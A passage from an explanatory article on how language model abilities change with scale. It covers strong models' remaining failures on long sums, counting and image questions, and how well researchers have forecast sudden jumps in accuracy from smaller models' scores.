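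A larger model may also learn the wrong rule more thoroughly. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while a wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb and so starts the question with "Can". Both rules fitted the training questions, but only the correct one fitted the test questions. Most three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they applied the wrong rule every time. Comparing just one model of each size could therefore have shown accuracy falling from around 70% to zero as size increased.

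Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two existing Qwen2.5 models and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, with 80 restarts for the main comparisons. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one with accuracy near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher. The smaller model's runs all reached that level too when MMLU made up more than 20% of the mixture.

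More relevant data thus had the same effect on the smaller model as extra parameters had on the larger one, as Huang and colleagues would expect. But the skill was modest. The runs that scored near zero had mostly failed to give a valid option at all, so the results largely separated models that had relearned the answer format from those that had not.

The usual error bars reflect only the choice of questions, so they do not cover this kind of variation. A drop between two models can be many standard errors wide and still disappear when someone retrains both. In the invented example, a researcher who found success rates of 40% and 60% at neighbouring sizes would need about 46 runs at each size for the difference to reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

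It is unclear how often this affects ordinary sums in large models, because Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected runs to differ, such as sums longer than any in training. A split between runs may not show up in training loss. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, training loss over 80 runs formed a single smooth peak, while loss on the MMLU questions fell into separate clusters.

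## How the strongest models still fail on simple tasks

Developers rarely publish the sizes of their strongest models, so these models can't be compared by size. Tests of them can still show which simple questions remain difficult after years of growth in size, data and training. The best models now correctly answer nearly all short sums and most plain questions about a single spatial relation. Their remaining failures mostly involve long inputs, many repeated steps or pictures.

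### Easy questions in 2024

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied whether larger models had become dependable on easy questions. A more "instructable" model is one trained further, for instance on human feedback, to follow instructions better. The researchers compared several model families and found that questions people consider easy were also easier for the models. But even with the larger, further-trained models, there was no level of difficulty below which a user could safely trust the answers.

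Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, said that such models do better on difficult tasks but become less reliable on simpler ones. He added that they tend to give plausible wrong answers where they might have declined to answer. His first point goes further than the study's abstract. Errors on easy questions may cause more trouble even if they persist without becoming more common, because someone who has watched a model solve hard problems is less likely to check its easy answers. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the study's authors, described this mismatch between people's expectations and the models' errors in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*.

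Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from four newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They called these examples anecdotal. Like Marcus's lists, the examples show that failures occur but not how often.

### Tasks that are easy but tedious

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models fail as an easy task gets longer. In one task, the model had to count how many times each word on a list appeared in a paragraph, and in another it had to count a single letter. A longer paragraph or list adds steps but doesn't make any step harder.

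The table gives scores on 20 problems per setting. The short paragraphs had 50 to 150 words and the longer ones 150 to 400. Each model had five tries at each problem, and the measure used conventionally counts a problem as solved if any try is right.

| Model | One word, short | One word, longer | Six words, short | Six words, longer | One letter, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
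| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 75% | 30% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95% | 90% | 95% | 35% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 65% | 45% | 5% | 10% |

With 20 problems, one answer changes a score by 5 points, so small differences mean little, but the larger differences are clear. The four models other than o1 all did far worse on six words in a longer paragraph than on one word in a short one. They also did worse on letters than on words, probably in part because models process text as tokens rather than individual letters.

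The reasoning model o1 was nearly perfect at these lengths, but its score fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in texts of at least 2,000 words. Better training let the model handle much harder versions of the task, but it still failed when the task became hard enough. Malek and colleagues attribute the failures across their tasks to models accumulating small errors, overlooking items in long texts, and guessing instead of doing the full calculation.

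They also changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious, and found that models still failed on some of them. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether all of them can end up the same colour, and the answer is no. The changed version has 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so the answer is yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

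Models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions, often because they repeated reasoning from the original. Every model did better when the researchers moved the same easy problem to a new setting, such as football fans changing teams. The models could therefore do the reasoning, but a memorised puzzle interfered with it, much as familiar meanings did in the Redefine task.

### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

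Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) applied the same idea to addition in *AI-rithmetic*. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 sums of two numbers of that length. They asked each model to write just the answer to each of the 10,000 sums.

The marking was lenient. A program removed commas and took whichever string of digits in the reply was closest to the right total. A reply that gave both the right total and a wrong one therefore counted as correct.

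Every model that worked without code fell well below 100% accuracy. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Bie and colleagues mention occasional errors even on two- and three-digit sums. For comparison, the largest GPT-3 model got just under 10% of five-digit problems right.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the wrong answers. Take 527 + 368, which is 895.

- **Misalignment:** the model shifts one number before adding. If it moves 527 one place to the left, it calculates 5270 + 368 = 5638.
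- **Close carry:** the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 527 + 368, the tens column is 2 + 6 plus the 1 carried from the units, which makes 9. A wrong carry from there gives 995. In 527 + 378 the tens column makes 10, and a missed carry gives 805 where the answer is 905.

The researchers counted an answer as a misalignment only if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum. A random answer would do so about 0.002% of the time.

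| Model | Errors of these two kinds | Digits per token | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 digit |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 digits |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 digits |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 digit |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 digit |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. These are shares of each model's errors, so they do not show how often the model was wrong. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and sometimes thousands of digits long.

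In the five models with a usual shift, the shift was the length of one full token. The models seem to lose their place by a token at a time. (The token lengths for Claude and Gemini are inferences from how the developers' software counts tokens.)

GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was divisible by three. Its software splits a number into groups of three from the left, with any remaining digits in a shorter last token. The number 123456789 becomes 123, 456 and 789, while 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 456 stands for 456 thousands in the first number but 456 tens in the second, so the model has to work out each token's value from the length of the whole number. This is a plausible reason for the extra errors, but Bie and colleagues show only that errors are more common when shorter tokens are present.

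Reading one digit at a time would not necessarily solve the problem, because the models that do so made more misalignment errors overall. The problem may instead come from mixing tokens of different lengths.

### Carry errors and the length of a sum

Close carries allow a simple prediction. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each close carry with probability p, whatever happens at the others, and makes no other errors. If a sum contains n close carries, then

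P(right answer) = (1 − p)^n

This has the same form as the exact-match formula for digits, but it counts only the columns where a carry is in doubt, which are about one in five on average. The table shows how accuracy would fall with length at that average.

| Digits in each number | Average close carries | Accuracy if p = 1% | Accuracy if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 60% |
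| 100 | 20 | 82% | 36% |

Under this formula, halving a small p roughly doubles the length at which accuracy falls to any given level. A model that carries more reliably than its predecessor would handle longer sums, but it would still fail once the sums were long enough.

To test the formula, the researchers selected sums about 75 digits long with exactly 15 close carries. Because they had chosen p for each model to match its observed error rate, they tested the formula on how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. The observed pattern was often close to the predicted one, especially for Gemma 3 27B. But several models were less likely to go wrong at the last close carry, near the units end, so their errors were not fully independent.

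Bie and colleagues observed that bigger models generally did better, but doubted that greater size alone would solve the problem. Their experiment can't show whether they were right, because its six models differ in much besides size. But the small model that Lee and colleagues trained could reliably add three-digit numbers and still failed on longer ones, so the training examples can limit a model long before its size does.

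Newer models have replaced all six, and the error rates should not be applied to their successors. More recent evidence comes from tests of counting.

### Counting identical items

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between, and asked how many there were. They lengthened the row one item at a time and asked once at each length. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not.

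The median counting capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models at the time, had a capacity of 317, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 had 89. Dai and Fan were prepared to test up to 3,000 items, but every model whose limit they could find began miscounting far below that.

Accuracy stayed near 100% up to the limit, then typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range equal to about a tenth of the capacity. If a model had the same small, independent chance of a mistake at each item, length would have to increase sevenfold for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. Counting errors therefore do not follow the formula for carries, and a user who saw perfect accuracy at 250 items would have little warning of failure at 350.

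The wrong answers followed patterns. Some were round numbers that looked like guesses, while others were off by exactly 100. In 32 of its 47 errors past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low. It made the same mistake when it had to write the number in words, so writing out the digits was not the cause. Dai and Fan could not rule out an error in the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer.

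Across 77 models compared with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. The effect varied greatly between models. In a closer study of six open-weight models, reasoning raised one model's capacity by 113% and lowered another's by 40%.

Dai and Fan's explanation is that written notes help only when a model can connect them to a place in the input. The note "50 so far" is of little use if the fiftieth "a" looks the same as every other. For comparison, they had models track four objects through a series of swaps, which a model can write down one by one. Reasoning helped 12 of 13 models on this task, and the number of swaps they could handle rose by a median factor of 4.6.

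In the six open-weight models, the researchers also estimated the count from internal activity. Beyond the limit, the estimate from an early layer still rose with the true number, though more slowly than before, while the estimate from the last layer fell. The models therefore still contained some information about the count that did not reach their answers.

Among the 103 models with published sizes, larger models tended to count further, with a correlation of 0.69 between total parameters and counting capacity. These models differ in more than size, so size may not be the cause. Median capacity rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while the amount of text that models can accept grew about 80-fold.

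Capacity also depends on how the row is written. One model counted 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Repeat measurements of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so a capacity of 317 is not clearly better than one of 270. People also find it tedious to count hundreds of identical letters, although they can mark off each one with a pencil.

### Getting easy questions right every time

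*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions from Google, uses shorter and more familiar tasks. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The paper reports results for 18 models.

The five best models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try. To test whether models would be right every time, the researchers arranged the questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. A model passed a family only if it answered all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models passed an average of 85.8% of the families.

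Some drop is inevitable when a single wrong answer out of 16 counts as failure. The table shows what would happen if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Chance on each try | At least one of four right | All four right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | almost 0% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 66% | 19% |
| 97% | over 99.9% | 89% | 61% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 96% | 85% |

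Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed about 70% of the question families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a small number of families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

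*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes between tasks a model cannot do and tasks it seems able to do but gets different results on when the question is repeated or slightly changed. Both kinds of failure can produce the same average score. A model that averages 90% on ten questions may always fail the same one, or it may fail each of them one time in ten.

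Inconsistency between runs matters most to people who let a model work unsupervised. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of 12 models as tools for automating medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed completely on at least one run. Someone who tested them only once might have ranked them among the best.

Scores on *Humanity's First Exam* overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because an original question was included only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. People also made mistakes on the questions. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt. The best models scored higher than that on a single attempt.

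Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of all errors to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting objects. Visual errors were common partly because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) included an image, but the error rate on those questions was also at least about twice the rate on text questions. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols.

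Harder visual tests show much larger gaps between models and people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions that require searching an image carefully, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions. GPT-5.5 solved nine of them (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 solved three (3.5%), while three people averaged 96.1%. None of the six models solved any of the five questions on tangled loops, while the people solved all five. With only five questions of each type, the scores for single types are rough, but the overall gap is too large to be due to chance.

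These later tests partly change the conclusions that Zhou and colleagues reached in 2024. On short questions in text, the strongest models now make few errors even when researchers look for weak points. But people still can't easily predict where the remaining errors will be. GPT-5 could do better on a longer sum than on a shorter one because of how its software splits numbers, and models that can solve research problems in mathematics may make mistakes when counting mugs.

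### Code tools

Many models can now write and run short programs, which can add 100-digit numbers without error. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with this ability switched on. It usually calculated the sum with a few lines of Python, and this was the only configuration whose accuracy did not drop substantially as the numbers got longer. It made its remaining errors when it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

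Anyone who needs correct sums should therefore let the model use code. Kelly and colleagues tested without it so that their results would reflect the model and not the software around it. Bie and colleagues also tested without it because they were using addition as an easily marked example of a wider problem, since developers can't build a separate fix for every weakness before they know about it. Such tests overstate the errors users will see in a product that runs code by default.

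Code also depends on the model to supply the right input. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool without counting them. Both copied correctly up to a few hundred items, then began to make mistakes. For longer rows, a script would count correctly only if other software passed it the original text. With a picture, the model may have to find the objects before a script can add them up, although it could also use code to enlarge part of the image. Faisal reports that the models had no access to code in *Humanity's First Exam*, so its results do not show how much code would help.

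## Forecasting a jump from the scores of smaller models

In a back-test, a forecaster hides a known result, predicts it from the remaining data and compares the prediction with the result. GPT-3's arithmetic scores suit this well because accuracy changed so much between the two largest models. Suppose a forecaster had seen Brown and colleagues' few-shot scores on three-digit subtraction for models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and had to guess the score at 175 billion.

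### Back-tests on GPT-3

Accuracy on this task rose from 0.10% at 350 million parameters to 1.05% at 6.7 billion. A power law through those two scores has the exponent

b = ln(1.05 / 0.10) / ln(6.7 / 0.35) = 0.80

and its prediction for the largest model is

1.05% × (175 / 6.7)^0.80 ≈ 14%

The largest model scored 94.2%.

A forecaster could not have predicted the jump from the smaller models' scores. The power law matches the scores of the three models between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters to within three correct answers out of 2,000. For the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, it predicts 1.8%, but the model scored 9.2%.

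A power law has no ceiling, so it can't describe accuracy all the way up. A logistic curve is an S-shape that flattens out near 0% and 100%. It treats the log odds of a right answer as a straight line on a logarithmic size axis:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b ln N

Here p is accuracy, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. Suppose the forecaster also has the 13-billion-parameter model's score and draws the curve through the last two points. The log odds rise from −4.55 at 6.7 billion parameters to −2.29 at 13 billion. On the logarithmic axis, the step from 13 to 175 billion is 3.9 times as long, so the log odds should rise by another 8.85, to 6.56, which corresponds to an accuracy of 99.9%.

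The curve predicts about three wrong answers in 2,000, but the model gave 116, for an accuracy of 94.2%. The prediction is close enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model will be able to subtract, but it is a poor forecast of the error rate.

The table applies the same method to eight of the ten arithmetic tasks. The method doesn't work on the five-digit tasks because the 6.7-billion-parameter model got nothing right, which makes the log odds undefined.

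| Task | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion, predicted | 175 billion, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 11.9% | 55.5% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 13.6% | 52.4% | over 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 0.90% | 8.40% | 99.9% | 80.4% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 1.05% | 9.20% | 99.9% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 0.15% | 0.40% | 16% | 25.5% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 0.05% | 0.40% | 93% | 26.8% |
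| Two-digit multiplication | 6.10% | 7.05% | 12% | 29.2% |
| Three one-digit numbers | 7.60% | 9.95% | 26% | 21.3% |

The method predicts best where accuracy had already started to climb steeply by 13 billion parameters. On multiplication, where accuracy had hardly changed by then, the prediction was less than half the actual score. That miss could be due to chance, because the two smaller models' scores differ by only 19 right answers out of 2,000. If we allow for the random choice of problems, the 95% range for the prediction runs from about 4% to 30%.

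Predictions for the four-digit tasks are even more sensitive to small differences in score. They are 16% for addition and 93% for subtraction, although the 13-billion-parameter model had the same score on both tasks and the largest model's scores were almost equal. The whole difference comes from the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which got three additions and one subtraction right. If it had got two subtractions right, the prediction for subtraction would have been 48%.

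Without the score at 13 billion parameters, the logistic curve does no better than the power law. Fitted to the scores at 2.7 and 6.7 billion, it predicts about 6% accuracy on three-digit subtraction at 175 billion. A smoother measure would not have improved the forecast, because the same fit to the estimated accuracy per digit predicts 37% per digit, or about 5% for whole answers. In this family, a forecaster could predict the jump only by including a model size at which it had already begun.

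### Forecasts from 2020 and 2021

Several people used Brown and colleagues' scores to forecast how larger models would perform. Most of these forecasts were about how further scaling would affect scores on particular tests, whereas Alexander's predictions gave dates but no model sizes.

*Predictions for GPT-N*, a 2020 post on LessWrong, sorted 63 tests by the shape of their curves, mostly by eye. Its author expected about half of the skills to gain little from larger models. Arithmetic was in the other half. The author called its curve exponential and thought accuracy on problems with three one-digit numbers might eventually reach 100%. A commenter suggested that the flat tasks might later take off as arithmetic had. The author agreed that this was possible, but replied that the arithmetic curve looked like a step only because of how OpenAI had drawn the graph. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues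 made a similar point about scoring.

The forecast for arithmetic was right about the direction of change. The list of skills that would level off included Word in Context. PaLM later did better than guessing on that task at 540 billion parameters, so the commenter was right about at least one of the skills. Some others, such as LAMBADA, had little room to improve because GPT-3 already scored well on them.

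Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used a more careful method, plotting accuracy against loss instead of parameter count. He did this because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, which is not the most efficient use of compute at every size. He grouped the tests into 11 categories and rescaled each score so that guessing gave 0 and the best possible result gave 1. He used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate the model size and amount of data needed to reach a given loss.

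Most categories looked roughly straight on this graph, but arithmetic, letter-scrambling puzzles and ANLI did not, so Finnveden declined to extend those three as straight lines. He fitted S-shaped curves to arithmetic and the puzzles, but warned that noisy data rarely show where such a curve will turn unless several points lie beyond the turn. He thought these tasks were narrow, so a model that starts to learn the method soon gets nearly every answer right.

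Google's PaLM gave him a chance to check the curves in 2022. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, he estimated the model's loss from its size and training data, because Google had not reported it. PaLM's average score fell almost exactly on the trend. The categories were less orderly:

- SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, was above its curve.
- Common sense and reading were on theirs.
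- Sentence completion, pronoun questions and factual questions were below.

The good average is weaker evidence than it looks. Finnveden pointed out that his weighting of the categories was arbitrary, and that two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above a trend based on GPT-3. He listed no result for arithmetic, so the comparison does not test his forecast for sums.

Commenters on another LessWrong post, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, made rougher forecasts about multiplication. One thought a model 10 to 100 times the size of GPT-3 might multiply five- or six-digit numbers, but based this on the belief that GPT-3 got about half of two-digit products right, when it got 29%. Another reasoned that accuracy had roughly tripled when size increased by a factor of 13. If that continued, five-digit products would require three more such increases, to about 400 trillion parameters.

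*GPT-4 Multiplication Competition*, a post from April 2023, reports that GPT-4 multiplied two-digit numbers consistently but needed guidance with six-digit ones. The post was a contest for readers to find the shortest prompt that would get 75% of six-digit products right. *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023) describes a long prompt that set out the times tables and showed how to split each number into hundreds, tens and units. The more optimistic commenter was therefore wrong about what GPT-4 could do unaided. Neither forecast can be checked against model size because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's.

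In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) predicted that scaling would make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. He argued that training penalises a model most heavily where its predictions are worst, so any extra capacity should go to its weakest skills first. Each skill would then improve slowly from an early stage, and a sudden "switch" from failure to success would be rare. He knew of one exception, GPT-3's arithmetic, which he could not explain.

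Huang and colleagues' work on competition between tasks suggests that if sums are rare in the training text, a model may learn them only after more common patterns.

Within months, nost added a correction noting that early BIG-bench results showed two example tasks that improved smoothly and two that jumped at around 100 billion parameters. His broader forecast, that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and little would come of scaling, was badly wrong, since models now solve research problems in mathematics. But those models owe much to reinforcement learning and other changes, so their success does not show what scaling alone would have achieved.

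*gpt-4 prediction*, an essay written before GPT-4's release, forecast that the model would not be very useful, but made no prediction about whether it could read Morse code, even though no earlier GPT model could. GPT-3 had needed more scale to learn simple sums than to become a skilled translator, an order that few people would have guessed, and the author saw no good reason to expect the ability to read Morse code to appear at one size rather than another.

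### Splitting questions by difficulty

Average accuracy can stay flat as models get larger, even while accuracy rises on some questions and falls on others. Wu and Lo tried to use these opposite trends to predict a jump before it happens. The invented scores below show how the trends can cancel.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 50% | 65% | 60% | 80% |
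| Hard questions | 24% | 9% | 14% | 40% |
| Average | 37% | 37% | 37% | 60% |

Someone who saw only the averages for the first three sizes would expect 37% at the fourth. The separate rows are slightly more informative, because they show that accuracy on the hard questions has already started to recover.

Wu and Lo tested 56 open-weight models from many families and placed them on a scale of training compute, not size. They needed a measure that would register small changes, so they used the probability each model gave to the right option as a share of the probability it gave to all the options. If that share is p, the score for a question is

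−(p − 1)^2

A perfect answer scores 0 and a confident wrong one scores close to −1. Suppose a model gives the four options probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, with the rest going to other text. If the first option is right, p is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5 and the score is −0.25. Giving all four options equal probability scores −0.56.

They found the point where accuracy began to climb by looking at the graph. It was about 3 × 10^22 training operations for MMLU and 6 × 10^22 for BIG-bench arithmetic, compared with the 2 × 10^22 or so that went into GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model. A question counted as hard if the models below that point did badly on it. The forecast then takes four steps:

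1. Sort the questions by difficulty and divide them into three equal groups.
2. Using only models below the threshold, fit one curve to the scores on the easy group and another to the scores on the hard group.
3. Extend both curves to higher levels of compute and take their average. The middle group is not needed.
4. Convert the result to accuracy, using a straight line fitted to the same small models.

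For the last step, suppose accuracy equals 0.9 plus the score. If the extended curves give −0.10 for easy questions and −0.50 for hard ones, the average score is −0.30 and the forecast accuracy is 60%.

Wu and Lo picked single questions to illustrate the two trends in three Pythia models. One asks which of four things is made from cacao seeds. The probability of "chocolate" was 37% at 70 million parameters, 71% at 160 million and 32% at 1 billion. Another asks how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80%. The probability of the right answer, 7, was 17%, 4% and 8% at the same three sizes.

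Wu and Lo attribute the dip on easy questions to double descent, a pattern in which larger models fit accidental features of their training data, and still larger ones learn more general features. For the hard questions, they adopt the distractor account. One MMLU question asks in which direction heat "doesn't flow", and the smaller models gave the right option the lowest probability of the four, as would happen if the negation had no effect on their answers.

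#### How well the forecasts did

Wu and Lo compared their forecasts with a single S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy. Their method predicted the rise on MMLU, which the S-curve missed. On arithmetic, the S-curve forecast fairly well but missed the acceleration, which their method captured. They also forecast the rise on a set of questions in Persian. On a test of analogies, their prediction was somewhat too high, while the S-curve stayed flat. They present these comparisons as graphs and give no average error, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

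Small changes to the method could spoil the forecast. Wu and Lo fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy questions and a parabola to the hard ones. Polynomials of higher degree gave poor forecasts. For MMLU, lowering the cut-off from 3 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^22 operations also made the fifth-degree version fail, although a third-degree curve still worked. A simpler method, which uses only the trend on hard questions, forecast better than the S-curve on MMLU and the Persian questions but worse on arithmetic.

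A more basic difficulty is that Wu and Lo knew where the jump was. They chose the cut-off by looking at the accuracy of models on both sides of it, so the fitted curves extend to the start of the rise. A forecaster who had not seen the jump would not know whether the largest available model was just below a threshold or a factor of 100 below it.

The choice of curve also partly determines the forecast. A parabola fitted to scores that fall and then flatten will always turn upwards if extended far enough, so it would predict a recovery even for a task on which accuracy fell and stayed low. Measuring how often this produces false alarms would require running the method on tasks that never recovered. Wu and Lo advise using several forecasting methods together for this reason.

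Sorting the questions into easy and hard could partly produce the opposite trends. If models knew nothing, but their guesses became more confident and more alike as they grew, questions on which the shared guess happened to be right would be labelled easy and the rest hard. Scores would then rise with size on the easy questions and fall on the hard ones, with no change in knowledge. This can't be the full explanation, because three tasks without a jump did not show the same opposing trends. Sorting the questions with one set of models and measuring the trends in another would show how much of the effect comes from the sorting.

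The format of the sums also matters, because the method needs a smooth measure that both separates easy questions from hard ones and tracks accuracy closely. The arithmetic test here is multiple choice. When Wu and Lo tried unscrambling words, a task with written answers, neither of the two measures they tested met both requirements. Even on multiple-choice arithmetic, using the right option's raw probability instead of its share removed the sharp rise and made the trend easier to forecast, but lowered the correlation with accuracy from 1.00 to 0.93. On the Persian questions, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.60.

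### Predicting from loss or from further training

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, from the research group Epoch AI, tests a method that resembles Finnveden's. The method first estimates a model's loss and converts it to the compute that a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss. This puts a large model trained on too little text and a small one trained on a lot of text on the same scale. The method then fits a curve that predicts test scores from that compute. To back-test it, the researchers fitted the curve without the models at the high end and measured its error on those models.

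Overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, were fairly predictable from the scores of smaller models. This is less helpful for forecasting one kind of question, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an average. If forecasts for 25 tasks are each typically wrong by 20 points, independently of one another, the forecast for their average will typically be wrong by only about 4. The average can therefore rise smoothly with model size even if accuracy on sums or left-and-right questions jumps.

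Another approach is to train a small model further on the task and see whether the model can learn it. nost pointed out that BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of Brown and colleagues' language tests after researchers trained it on examples of each. He took this as a sign that prompting badly underestimates what models know. He also noted that a larger model may score higher on a few-shot test because it is better at guessing the task from the prompt, which would make the gain from size look bigger than it is.

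Further training removes that ambiguity, but it can give a warning far too early. Lee and colleagues' model learned three-digit addition almost perfectly with 10.6 million parameters. This shows that even a small model can learn the skill, but not how large a general model must be to learn it from ordinary text. That size depends on how often sums occur in the text.

### How often the curves are regular

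All these methods assume that some regular curve connects small models to large ones. Lourie and colleagues write the assumption as

f(y) = a g(x) + b

where x is the loss on a held-back text, y is the score on a task, and f and g are fixed transformations such as a logarithm. If the assumption holds, a few small models are enough to find a and b, and the line can be extended. A jump or a U-shape breaks it, because the part of the curve before the break follows a different line from the part after.

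Only 39% of the 46 re-examined tasks fitted the assumption of a straight-line trend, although all of them came from well-known tests. For most of the tasks, a forecaster who extended a straight line from smaller models' scores would have used the wrong kind of curve.

The choice of held-back text can reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, two collections of web text and other sources. The RedPajama models reached a given score on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but at a lower loss when it was measured on computer code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both cases. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, the two groups followed the same line relating loss to score when loss was measured on C4,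 but training on C4 appeared much better when loss was measured on code.

A model trained on C4 is good at predicting text like C4, so its loss there is low for reasons that have little to do with conversation or common sense. Loss is therefore a reasonable substitute for size when comparing models from one family trained on the same mixture of text, but it is much less reliable across families.

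The set-up of the test matters too, as it did for CommonsenseQA and BoolQ. MMLU scores improved in both studies that Lourie and colleagues compared, but were much noisier in one than in the other. They conclude that researchers have to check for a regular trend in their own setting before relying on it. They also mention work on choosing the best mixture of training data for a large model, in which picking the mixture that did best in small models worked at least as well as extrapolating. Small models can evidently show which of two options is better even when they predict the final score poorly.

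### Why size has become a weaker guide

A forecast based on parameter count can be correct for one model family and wrong for another. The logistic curve for GPT-3's two-digit addition scores reaches 80% at about 18 billion parameters. GPT-J, from a different developer, reached 80% with 6 billion, although the prompts differed.

A small improvement in training can lower loss as much as a large increase in parameters. Under the 2020 scaling law, a change to the data or the algorithm that lowers loss by 5% at a fixed size matches the effect of doubling the parameters, and one that lowers it by 16% matches the effect of multiplying them by ten.

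Google's PaLM 2 was an early example of a large model outperforming a larger predecessor. According to its technical report, quoted in Willison (2023), the largest PaLM 2 model is significantly smaller than the largest PaLM model but significantly better at a range of tasks, including reasoning. Google credited careful data selection and a more efficient design. The smaller model also used more training compute, so part of the gain came from training it for longer.

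By 2026, such changes mattered more than scale, at least at one leading developer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan still described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

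He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind these models. Overestimates shift every point on a forecaster's graph to the right. If the estimates are ten times too high, an ability that appears at 10^25 operations will seem to need 10^26, and it will appear sooner than someone waiting for a model of that scale expects.

Better methods also lower the threshold over time. Suppose a task needs 10^24 training operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. After two years it needs about 10^23, and after four about 10^22. A developer whose models never grew would still pass the threshold eventually. Forecasting when ordinary models will stop failing at the task therefore requires an estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress as well as a curve of accuracy against scale.

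### What a smooth loss curve leaves out

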